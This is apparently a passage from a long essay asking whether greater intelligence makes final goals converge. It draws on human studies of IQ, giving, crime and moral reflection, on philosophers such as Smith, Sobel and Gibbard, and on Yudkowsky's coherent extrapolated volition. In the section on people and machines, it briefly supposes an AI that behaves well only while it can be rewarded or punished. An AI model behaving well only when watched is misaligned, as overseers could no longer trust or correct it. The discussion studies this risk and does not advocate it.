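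Earlier researchers sometimes found that people who approve of such sacrifices do better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Those puzzles measure willingness to stop and think as well as ability. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that this willingness helps explain the link, perhaps because people's initial horror fades when they take longer to answer.

### College and moral improvement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice must stop regarding education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". He thinks they plainly are such instruments, so he rejects the practical version of the thesis. He accepts that a machine could master moral philosophy without ever using it to question its desire for paperclips, but denies that this would obviously happen.

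*Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* (Isen, Ludeke and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota from the age of 17 and measured their traditionalism, which includes support for religious authority and strict discipline. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the study, says that intelligence had no link with traditionalism at 17. By 29, people who never went to college had become slightly more traditional, whatever their intelligence. Those who did go had become less traditional, and the most intelligent had changed the most.

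The simple comparison may have hidden a relationship between intelligence and attitudes at 17. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness*, an analysis of 3,330 people of that age, observes that teenagers with nontraditional attitudes are often also delinquent, and that delinquents tend to be less intelligent. This could cancel out a tendency for more intelligent teenagers to hold nontraditional attitudes.

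But if intelligence were enough to change people's moral attitudes, bright people who skipped college should also have changed during their twenties. Bright students may simply learn more of what their professors teach. Isen and colleagues also suggest that these students may be quicker to notice and adopt prestigious opinions, at least on the surface. Since people who skip college often marry and have children earlier, family life could account for some of the difference.

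College's effect on students' moral views also depends on what they study and on their parents' politics. *College and the "Culture War"* examines students who majored in the humanities, arts or social sciences. Those with conservative parents did not become significantly more progressive in their moral views or less concerned about social order than people from similar homes who had no higher education. For students with liberal parents, studying these subjects had no significant effect on moral relativism.

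If intelligence mainly helps people absorb what their surroundings teach, then how their values shift depends on what they are taught. In 1931, two years before Hitler took power, Germany's national student union elected a Nazi as its leader. Aaronson replies to such examples that Nazi academics were mostly second-rate people who resented colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, though he allows a few exceptions. The Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard is hard to dismiss in this way, since he had won a Nobel Prize in 1905.

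Education could also improve people's conduct without changing what they want for its own sake. A father who learns that whooping cough can kill babies will have his daughter vaccinated because he already loves her. The same lesson would not move a father who did not care whether his daughter lived. So someone can accept orthogonality and still support schools. Aaronson's argument counts against orthogonality only if education changes final goals. A questionnaire about religious authority and discipline cannot show whether it does, because a graduate who stops believing in strict discipline may still want what he wanted before, which is for his children to be happy.

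### Giving, voting and cooperating

Behaviour may be better evidence than questionnaires. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) linked the military test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, to official records of what they did decades later. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for every one standard deviation (15 IQ points) increase in test score. The second column compares the brothers in 5,890 twin pairs.

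| Behaviour | Whole sample | Between twins |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to a major charity, 2012–2015 | 41% | 26% |
| Voted in the 2009 European election | 30% | 11% |
| Had an environmentally friendly car | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases. If men with average scores voted at the national rate of 45.5%, a 30% increase would mean that about 59% of men who scored one standard deviation higher voted, and roughly four in ten did not.

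Comparing twins removes much of the influence of family and neighbourhood. That influence explains part of the link between intelligence and giving, and most of the link between intelligence and voting. Adjusting for income, education and family situation made little further difference. In a revised version that the journal published in 2026, the link with cars was no longer statistically significant between twins (Petrova, 2026, *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*). The twins include non-identical pairs, so genes that affect both intelligence and generosity could explain some of the remaining links.

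This is the best evidence that more intelligent people behave somewhat more generously, but it is weaker evidence that they care more about others. Elinder and Erixson mention that giving may cost intelligent people less, because they can more easily earn the money back, and that they may better understand how helping others brings favours in return. Official records also miss a lot of kindness, such as repairing a neighbour's roof. Among the roughly 600 people in the registers who had taken a survey, those with higher test scores described themselves as more altruistic, but people may not describe themselves accurately.

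Laboratory games can remove some of the selfish reasons for helping. In the dictator game, for instance, a player decides how much money to give a stranger, who can do nothing in return. Elinder and Erixson cite nine earlier experiments with games like this. More intelligent players gave less in four and more in three, and the other two showed no link.

Results are more consistent when players can reward each other later. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated games at American colleges, which found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more for every extra 100 points in their college's average SAT score. This compares colleges, so it does not show that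 the cleverest students within each college cooperated most.

*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes a repeated-game experiment by Proto and colleagues in which highly intelligent groups did not cooperate more at first but learned to as the game went on. This difference disappeared when the game was likely to end sooner. The review also mentions a study by Yamagishi and colleagues in which players who pursued their own interest tended to have higher IQs, and may have been selfish only when they expected no consequences. In these games, cooperation looks more like a means that intelligent people use well than something they want for its own sake.

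*What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026), by Chris Dawson, found that among 24,140 people in Britain, those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to trust others, even after allowing for their present circumstances. The link was about half as strong among people who had grown up with disadvantages such as a workless household or time in care, according to the University of Bath, where Dawson works. He suggests that intelligent people in stable surroundings learn that trusting others usually turns out well, and that people in harsher surroundings have fewer chances to learn this. If he is right, intelligence changes how people expect strangers to behave, but need not change how much they care about them.

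*To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) uses a trust game in which one player can hand money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Players who were good at resisting tempting wrong answers handed over more money, but were not significantly more likely to repay someone who had trusted them. Handing over money can be a good investment, while returning it costs the second player money and brings no reward unless the players will meet again.

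Reasoning may also affect how people help more than whether they want to. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* reports that most measures of reasoning ability were associated with attitudes and behaviour favouring effective and even-handed help, although many of the associations were not statistically significant. Associations with general self-reported helpfulness were often weaker, and some were negative.

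### Crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, studied 700,514 Swedish men. On a nine-point scale of cognitive ability, men convicted of a violent crime averaged 3.8 and the other men averaged 5.2. Among pairs of full brothers, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of this research. Yet if the scores follow a bell curve, about 22% of the convicted men scored above the other men's average.

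Poverty explains little of this link. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town where the men grew up changed the coefficient only from −0.19 to −0.18. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites an early meta-analysis that found an average correlation of only −0.09 between social class and crime. But when Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the coefficient shrank to −0.10. Errors in the test could explain shrinkage only to between −0.17 and −0.14, so something else that brothers share, such as their parents' behaviour or some of their genes, must account for the rest.

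Self-control is another likely explanation. Griffith, Nowalis and Monroe-Gulick combined 37 studies of executive functioning, which includes planning and holding back impulses, and found that people involved with the justice system scored 0.55 standard deviations lower than others. A larger meta-analysis by Hutten et al., covering 101 studies and 12,789 people, found a gap of 0.44 across mental abilities in general. The gap largely vanished when the comparison group was non-offenders with clinical problems. Weak test performance may therefore reflect general difficulties that are not specific to offenders.

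The link is also concentrated among offenders whose trouble began in childhood and persisted. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* cites research in which these delinquents had IQs 17 points below average, while those who were delinquent only as teenagers were just 1 point below. Convictions also count only people who are caught, and *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* notes that intelligent people may avoid rearrest partly because they are harder to catch.

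Someone who cares little about a shopkeeper may still not rob her because he fears prison, so researchers need a more direct measure than crime to learn whether intelligence affects how much people care about others. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, comes closer by examining psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which all involve disregard for other people's well-being. It found no meaningful relation between intelligence and these traits, except for a small negative correlation with the side of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial conduct. This pattern would be expected if intelligence helped people control themselves without making them care more about others.

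### From people to machines

Commenters on LessWrong debated whether the correlation between IQ and crime in humans gives any reason to expect superintelligent machines to behave well. One thought that believers in orthogonality had neglected the research on this correlation. Another replied that nobody should extend it all the way to superintelligence. By analogy, the commenter said, large rockets like the Saturn V blow up less often than small ones built by start-ups, but it would be foolish to throw together a rocket a hundred times larger and trust it to be safe.

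The second commenter challenged anyone who took the extrapolation seriously to write it down, which Frisell and colleagues' results make possible. Their coefficient for full brothers implies that roughly 20% of men at the bottom of the ability scale have a violent conviction, about 6% in the middle and about 1% at the top. Continuing the same curve to an IQ of 250 gives a less than one in 20 million chance of a violent conviction. But the curve summarises the behaviour of Swedish men who have families, jobs and a fear of prison, so it doesn't describe a mind without them.

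Even within the human range, the relation between IQ and offending may not be linear. Schwartz (2015) discusses a study in which people in the lowest IQ category were not the most likely to offend, and a later analysis by Mears and Cochran that found a clearly curved relation.

The first commenter answered that large rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so people spend more on testing them. He saw no similar explanation for intelligent humans. He thought that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, someone should explain why they appear to be related in people.

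The links found in the population studies may exist because parents, teachers, employers and courts reward cooperation and punish violence, and intelligent people are better at learning what brings rewards and at resisting impulses that would hurt them. As we would expect if this is right, the links weaken when cooperation is less likely to be rewarded, for example among people who grew up with fewer reasons to trust others, or when a game will probably end soon. Another LessWrong commenter added that humans are a tiny region of the space of possible minds, so a correlation among humans may be weak evidence about other minds.

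The correlation might carry over to AI systems, because people also reward them for good behaviour and correct them for bad. A more capable system might learn to behave better for much the same reason as a bright child. But if it learned only that good behaviour benefits it, it would have less reason to behave well once nobody could reward or punish it.

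## Whether reflection and knowledge bring people to the same goals

Clever people may want different things because they have not thought for long enough. Lenard, for example, seems never to have examined his hatred of Jews with the ability he used to study electrons. Someone who believes in convergence can therefore accept all the evidence about gifted people and still expect them to agree once they know the relevant facts and have thought everything through.

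This objection needs an account of what it means to think everything through. If disagreement always meant that people had not reflected properly, no disagreement could count against convergence. The account therefore has to define proper reflection without referring to the conclusions people reach.

Michael Smith offered such an account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) summarises it before criticising Smith's use of it. On this account, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. To deliberate correctly, she must imagine her options vividly, make no mistakes about means and ends, and care whether her desires are coherent and justified. She must also be free of depression and apathy. The account does not specify what she should want, but Smith claimed that all fully rational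 agents would end up with the same desires. He also claimed that if they would not, nobody has a reason to do anything.

### What would count as the same desires

By Smith's standard, as Sobel explains it, desires match if they have the same content from each person's own point of view. Two mothers who would each rescue her own child from a fire have converged. So have egoists who each want only their own pleasure, even if they fight constantly.

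Whether people share a desire also depends on how specifically we describe it. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or may both just want to hear some music. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but a saint and a serial killer could both want that. If Smith could switch to a vaguer description whenever two people seemed to disagree, his claim would be safe from counterexamples but uninteresting.

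Tastes are a problem for the more detailed kind of agreement, since nobody expects perfect reasoning to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answers that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. All rational agents could then share the desire to drink whatever they like.

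Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes, but not with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He holds his opposition to cruelty as an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. For Smith's agents to converge, they must agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree about the ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat clothes as only a matter of taste, and reason would have to resolve that difference too.

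People hold some ideals without thinking that others should share them. A monk may want to live in silence, and would consider it a failure if he came to enjoy chatting, yet see nothing wrong or irrational in his sister's talkativeness. Sobel points out that Smith must expect full rationality either to eliminate such ideals or to show the monk that reason required silence all along. Many of the things people build their lives around are personal ideals of this kind, so people who agreed completely about morality could still want very different things for their own sake.

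### Why Smith gave up his first argument

Smith thought that a desire someone has only because of the desires she happened to start with is arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires give no reasons. Sobel replies that this is the point in dispute. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and could be rational without that preference, but he thinks it gives him a good reason to choose chocolate. On Smith's original view, if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, similarly argues that people can take their moral commitments seriously without expecting all rational agents to share them.

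These replies concern whether reasons depend on convergence. Smith appealed to experience on the separate question of whether convergence would happen. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement and that people have resolved disputes that once looked hopeless. He thought the best explanation was that they were discovering moral truths by reasoning.

Smith has since withdrawn the argument he built on this. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to make all his beliefs and desires fit together and carefully considers the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, while Shcanlon concludes that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each is completely satisfied with his grounds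 for dismissing the other's premises.

To say which of them reasoned badly, Smith would need to know which premises deserve belief. He can't identify those premises as the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because in his theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. He had once hoped to disqualify people for groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not define either without first assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have. He calls his attempt to vindicate morality in this way a failure.

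Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who has no reason to spare his victims. Smith replied that such a man is arrogant, because he trusts his own opinion over nearly everyone else's. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate and that Smith's theory demands a lot, since it requires unanimity. A criminal could listen humbly to every argument against theft and find that they all start from a concern for shopkeepers that he doesn't have.

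The argument fails when it infers that people with informed and coherent desires will have identical desires. Knowledge would reconcile the two advisers, who disagreed only about the chance of a war, but nobody can identify a similar mistake that explains the difference between Shinger and Shcanlon.

### Caligula without mistakes

The Roman emperor Caligula had a reputation for enjoying cruelty. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagines an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs and never contradicts himself. He can imagine exactly what his victims feel, which makes him a more skilful torturer. He could even have undergone every torture he inflicts.

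Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think this Caligula must have made a mistake, because in their view anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to morality. Sharon Street thinks he need not have made one. In her view, both reasons and moral facts depend on the attitudes agents actually have, so she accepts that he has reason to torture people, but adds that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up.

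Street also stresses how strange the imagined Caligula would have to be. Someone who cares about nothing except suffering has no friends he would miss, no pride in his city and no wish for anyone's respect. He is more like an alien than a cruel human. The historical Caligula cared about other things, including his sister Drusilla, whom he declared a goddess after she died. A patient friend might have used those attachments to argue him out of some of his cruelty.

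The example therefore counts against any claim that every possible agent would reach the same goals. Smith needs a claim about every possible agent because, as he explains, it would still be an accident if everyone who actually exists happened to want only pleasure. The example puts no limit on Caligula's intelligence, so it also counts against the convergence thesis. But an imaginary case is not evidence against the weaker claim that most human beings would agree after enough reflection.

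### Arguments from being an agent

Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to find something that even Caligula cannot consistently deny. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever I act, I have a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
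4. My ground for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

The first step is doubtful for perverse people, who sometimes do a thing precisely because it seems bad. But the main problem is the third step. A chess player needs her queen and very much wants her opponent not to take it, but she does not have to think that he ought not to. If she generalises from her own case, as the fifth step requires, she concludes only that every player wants to keep their own queen, which she already knew. Caligula can reason the same way about freedom and well-being, since he needs his own and takes them from his victims because he sees that they need theirs.

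If the third step worked, Gewirth would have found a limit on how agents may pursue their goals. The orchid breeder and the calculator of pi could both respect that limit and keep their different goals.

Smith now relies on a different argument, based on agency. He observes that some kinds of thing set their own standard for what counts as a good one. A good parasite feeds successfully off its host, whatever we think of parasites. Smith thinks agents are such a kind, and that the best agents are those who most reliably do what they have most reason to do, in any circumstances they might face.

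He then asks what could stop an agent from doing so. One obstacle is the agent's own past. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays shows how this might happen. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version, taken from Street, in which his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he cheerfully books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. Other people are another obstacle, since their wants may conflict with the agent's.

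An agent could succeed because his later selves and neighbours happen to have desires that fit with his own, or because he is powerful enough to dominate everyone. Smith thinks such success is fragile, because slightly different circumstances would end it. It would be much more secure if everyone wanted, for its own sake, that all agents be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and also wanted not to interfere with one another. He concludes that an ideal agent has both desires and lives among others who share them, and that anyone without them is open to criticism.

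This avoids the difficulty about Shinger and Shcanlon because it starts with no moral premises. But Caligula may accept that he is a poor example of an agent and not care. A tapeworm can be an excellent parasite without giving anyone a reason to become more like it. David Enoch has raised this kind of objection to other attempts to derive morality from agency. Smith's comparison also assumes that the ideal agent lives among other ideal agents. Someone who has to live among ordinary people might get what he wants more reliably by keeping a large bodyguard than by wanting everyone to flourish, although the real Caligula's assassins included officers of his guard.

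Even if Smith's argument succeeded completely, it would establish only two shared final goals. Agents would still have to balance these against everything else they wanted, which Smith does not claim would be the same for all of them.

### Would reflection remove arbitrary goals?

People sometimes lose interest in a goal when they realise how they acquired it. A man who realises that he supports his football club only because he was born near its ground may care a little less whether it wins. Perhaps a sufficiently reflective agent would examine all its goals this way and keep only those that are not arbitrary. Avoiding pain might be one such goal, since pain seems bad to anyone who feels it, whatever their background.

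To become very capable, an agent may have to improve its own methods of making decisions, which takes something like philosophical ability. People who are good at examining how to make decisions also tend to examine which goals to pursue. If both depend on the same ability, an agent that became very capable would also become inclined to question its goals.

An agent that recognises its goal is arbitrary still needs a motive to drop it. A captain with arbitrary beliefs about where the rocks are could sink her ship, so she has reason to correct them whatever port she is heading for. An arbitrary choice of port, however, does not make her sail any worse. Similarly, well-founded beliefs help a paperclip maximiser make more paperclips, but abandoning its goal would result in fewer. It would give up the goal only if it already cared more about not being arbitrary, which is another final goal that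 an agent might or might not have.

This reply works best for agents with definite goals, which humans may not have. Much of what people want is vague, changeable and weakly held, and they may also want their goals not to be arbitrary. Reflection could then change their goals a great deal, but it still might not lead them to the same ones, because they may disagree about what is arbitrary. One person might decide that only pleasure and pain survive scrutiny. A second might think it arbitrary to count pleasure and leave out knowledge. A third might conclude that every goal is arbitrary, including the avoidance of pain, and return to the goals she had before.

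### What moral philosophers think

If reflection leads to agreement, professional philosophers should show some sign of it. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which centres on character), 32% deontology (duties) and 31% consequentialism (results). Respondents could choose more than one. Philosophers have argued about these theories for centuries without agreeing on one.

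Continuing disagreement about what makes acts right is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a few more decades of study would settle the question. But people who disagree about this may still share final goals. A consequentialist and a Kantian may both send money to a malaria charity because they care about the children. The consequentialist may also believe that only happiness matters in the end and still love her daughter for her own sake.

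Philosophers agree much more about some particular cases. About 75% of respondents thought capital punishment impermissible and 18% thought it permissible. A question closer to final goals was whether you would enter a machine that gave you whatever experiences you liked while your body floated in a tank. Someone who ultimately wants only pleasant experiences should say yes. About 77% said no and 13% said yes, which suggests that most respondents want something more than experience, such as really having friends.

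Their training may not be the reason, however, since many people who have never studied philosophy also refuse the machine. People may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they have. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, about half wanted to stay in it.

Philosophers' behavior is a check on whether they want what they say is valuable. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects about such things as voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. They compared some of the professors' answers with what the professors did.

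Opinions differed most clearly about meat. On a nine-point scale, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal at their last evening meal, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Ethicists also behaved about as well as the other professors in the other areas the survey covered. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and got similar results, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

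One explanation is that the ethicists' final goals never changed. Schwitzgebel suggests in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures* that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. Someone with that goal can discover that eating meat is wrong and still eat it because her colleagues do. Another explanation is weakness of will, in which she does want to spare animals but wants the meat more when it's time to eat. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, years of thinking about ethics changed these people's beliefs much more than their behavior.

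A short ethics course seems to have had more effect on what beginners eat. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29% of the second. In campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

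The typical opinion moved in the direction the reading favoured, but the students agreed less, since a group that splits 43 to 57 is further from unanimity than one that splits 29 to 71. If further discussion brought the figure to 90%, they would agree more than they did at the start, so the rise in disagreement may be a stage on the way to consensus, or it may last. The receipts also don't show whether anyone acquired a new final goal, since a student who already disliked cruelty might only have learned what happens on farms.

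### Countries and centuries

Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Schooling and access to information grew greatly in those years, yet the countries' values moved further apart. They diverged most over tolerance and self-expression, between rich Western countries and much of the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries' values became more alike.

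This is evidence against the idea that knowledge by itself quickly makes values agree, but it is weaker evidence about where the process ends. Suppose two countries both start at 2 on a ten-point scale of tolerance. Forty years later one has reached 8 and the other 3, and a century after that both are at 8. A survey of the first forty years would show only divergence, and its figures would be the same if the two countries never converged again.

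Many of the survey's questions are also about means as much as ends. One example is whether obedience is an important quality in a child. A mother in a dangerous city may value obedience because it keeps her son alive, while a mother in a safe suburb may not need it, though she also wants her son to live. People hold some of these values for their own sake, especially religious ones, but the answers don't distinguish those from values held as means.

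Slavery is the best-known case of a deep disagreement that people seem to have settled. Aristotle had the intelligence and leisure to reflect on it, and he argued that some people are slaves by nature. In the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slave-owning outright, but few followed him. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 and Mauritania did so in 1981. No government now defends slavery in public.

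Sobel explains that a case like this would support Smith only if people came to agree because of facts and logic, after starting from radically different moral outlooks. He lists other things that have often produced moral agreement, including bad reasoning, reasoning addressed to people in no position to object, reasoning that persuaded people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education, and speakers who convinced others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their case.

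Abolition passes the first of these tests and only partly passes the others. Argument and testimony mattered, and the 1789 autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, sold widely in Britain. But the United States needed a civil war to end slavery, the Royal Navy pressed other countries to give up the slave trade, and Parliament voted £20 million to compensate British slave owners. Many British campaigners were also Quakers or evangelicals who argued from the Bible to other Christians. Sobel notes that this is awkward for Smith, who agreed with Parfit that religious belief had held back moral reasoning. If so, agreements that rested on religion are poor evidence of what free reasoning would produce.

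But if agreement that comes from force and custom is no evidence for convergence under reflection, as he argues, then disagreement with the same causes is no evidence against it. The countries Jackson and Medvedev studied drifted apart, but not because their citizens had all thought carefully and reached different answers.

Abolition may not have required new final goals either. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood's pottery began to make a medallion of a kneeling man in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question appeals to a concern for other men that buyers were supposed to have already. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", is harder to explain. He had captained slave ships, so he can hardly have lacked the facts, yet he stayed in the trade for years after his religious conversion. He publicly condemned it only in 1788, more than thirty years after he left the sea. Either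 he slowly came to care about people he had not cared about before, or he finally applied to them a concern he had always professed.

People also agree more in what they say than in what they do. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Those who profit from forced labour rarely defend it, but they evidently want other things more than they want it to end.

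### Agreement without moral facts

Reflective people could come to agree even if there are no moral facts for them to find. Similar eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates because both faced the problem of forming an image from light. Social creatures also face common problems and may reach similar solutions. A society that valued paperclips above everything and one that valued staples above everything would probably both forbid theft, keep promises and try not to waste steel, because otherwise each would produce less of what it valued.

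Gibbard makes a related case for human beings in lectures on how people with different aims could live together on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. People whose efforts conflict lose what they could have gained by cooperating. He argues that any consistent set of rules that avoids this loss and that everyone could accept would have to be utilitarian in an important way, because it would advance all their aims taken together.

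The paperclip and staple societies might well accept such rules, but they would still disagree about what the steel is for. Like other agreements about means, theirs might last only while it was useful. Some human morality seems to go beyond useful agreements. People leave money to strangers born after their death, who can do nothing for them in return. Cooperation may have produced a habit of caring about others that then extended beyond its original use. If evolution tends to produce this habit in social animals, reflective members of different species might share it. We can't tell from humans alone, because people who reflect together also copy one another.

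Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a way for a very powerful AI to act without knowing how much people would agree. Yudkowsky wanted what the AI should do not to depend on its designers' moral opinions. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B.

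Yudkowsky would extend this to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes only where they converge. Yudkowsky thinks it should be harder to establish agreement than to block it, so he suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60%.

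The phrase about growing up together brings in some of the influences that Sobel wanted to exclude. People who grow up together come to share a vocabulary, and perhaps a few prejudices, so if they agree, we can't tell how much of their agreement is due to reason. This matters less for Yudkowsky's purpose than for Smith's, because Yudkowsky wants to know what existing people would agree on. Someone like Caligula would be one person among billions, and Yudkowsky doesn't need every possible agent to agree.

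The results might still depend on how the AI extrapolates. If Fred reads Singer first, he may become a utilitarian, and if he reads Scanlon first, he may never find utilitarianism tempting. It is not obvious which of these outcomes is what Fred "would want if he knew more". Sobel and other philosophers doubt that the idea of a perfectly informed deliberator makes sense. Part of the difficulty is that some knowledge prevents other knowledge. Nobody can know what it is like to live contentedly in a remote village, unaware of any other life, while also knowing what all the other lives are like.

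The proposal could do some good even if final goals never converge. Nearly everyone would want an AI to deflect a large asteroid, whether they hope to raise children, serve God or finish a proof. If people still shared only wishes like this after reflection, the AI would protect them from a few disasters and otherwise leave them to disagree.

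## Whether human intelligence lies near a convergence threshold

Perhaps no human is intelligent enough for convergence to begin. Water stays liquid as it cools from 20°C to 5°C, and freezes only at 0°C. Final goals might likewise stay equally varied until intelligence passes some threshold, and then become much more alike. If that threshold is above the intelligence of the cleverest people, neither the variety of goals among gifted people nor the disagreement among philosophers is evidence against convergence.

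When Armstrong posted his argument on LessWrong, a commenter suggested that its real subject was "upscalability", the claim that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. A threshold is a level of intelligence at which upscalability fails. A paperclip maximiser can exist just below it, but just above it none can, or hardly any do. Armstrong's paper quotes someone who wondered how good a computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. Someone who believes in a threshold can agree that no amount of skill at chess would be enough, but then has to say which ability would be, and why a slightly weaker form of it has no effect.

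### Four hypotheses and what they predict

The table gives invented figures for the spread of final goals at different levels of intelligence, with the spread among people of average intelligence set at 100. The column headings are standard deviations above the human average. About one person in 740 is at +3 or higher, and the most intelligent of eight billion people would be a little above +6.

| Hypothesis | +3 | +10 | +100 |
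|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradual narrowing, 3.5% per standard deviation | 90 | 70 | 3 |
| Threshold just above humans, at +7 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Threshold far above humans, at +50 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

Of the four hypotheses, only gradual narrowing makes a distinct prediction within the human range. A threshold might not be perfectly sharp, so the near threshold could already affect a few people. But if its effect began at five standard deviations above the mean, only about 2,300 people alive would be above that level, and they would be hard to find. A shift in the average, such as the greater generosity of Swedes with high test scores, is compatible with all four hypotheses.

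Goals could also become more varied as intelligence rises. One of Bostrom's three exceptions to orthogonality is that some systems are too unintelligent to hold a complicated goal. He calls all three exceptions weak, but Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, thinks at least two of them are strong. If complicated goals need intelligence, each increase in intelligence makes new goals possible. A mouse cannot want to prove a theorem. The ants in a colony pursue much the same things, whereas humans include monks, arms dealers and stamp collectors. If that trend continued, superintelligent agents would have more varied goals than people do. Variety might also rise with intelligence up to some level and then fall, in which case new goals could hide a narrowing that had already begun among humans.

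### What diversity among the ablest people would show

If someone starts with the probabilities in the first column of the next table and then learns that a good study found no narrowing among the ablest people, they can revise the probabilities with Bayes' theorem. They multiply each probability by the chance of that finding if the hypothesis is true, then divide each product by the sum of the four products, which is 0.76.

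| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of finding no narrowing | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Gradual narrowing | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Near threshold | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Far threshold | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

All the numbers are assumed, but the 0.2 is roughly the chance that a study of 677 gifted people and 677 others would miss a 10% fall in spread. The other probabilities are below 1 because a study can find narrowing either by chance or because able people went to the same universities.

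The finding lowers the probability of gradual narrowing from 20% to 5%. It does not change the odds between no convergence and a threshold above humans, which remain even. The probability of any kind of convergence therefore falls only from 60% to 53%.

Nobody seems to have run such a study yet, but we can see that very able people want different things. If the chance of seeing that much variety is 0.95 when goals do not narrow within the human range and 0.7 when they narrow gradually, this observation lowers the probability of gradual narrowing only from 20% to about 16%.

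### A narrowing too slow to notice

Gradual narrowing could also be much slower than in the table. If the spread of goals fell by 1% for each standard deviation of intelligence, about 97% of it (0.99³) would remain at +3 and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) at +100. Agents at +100 would count as having converged by Armstrong's definition, because their goals would vary less than human goals do now.

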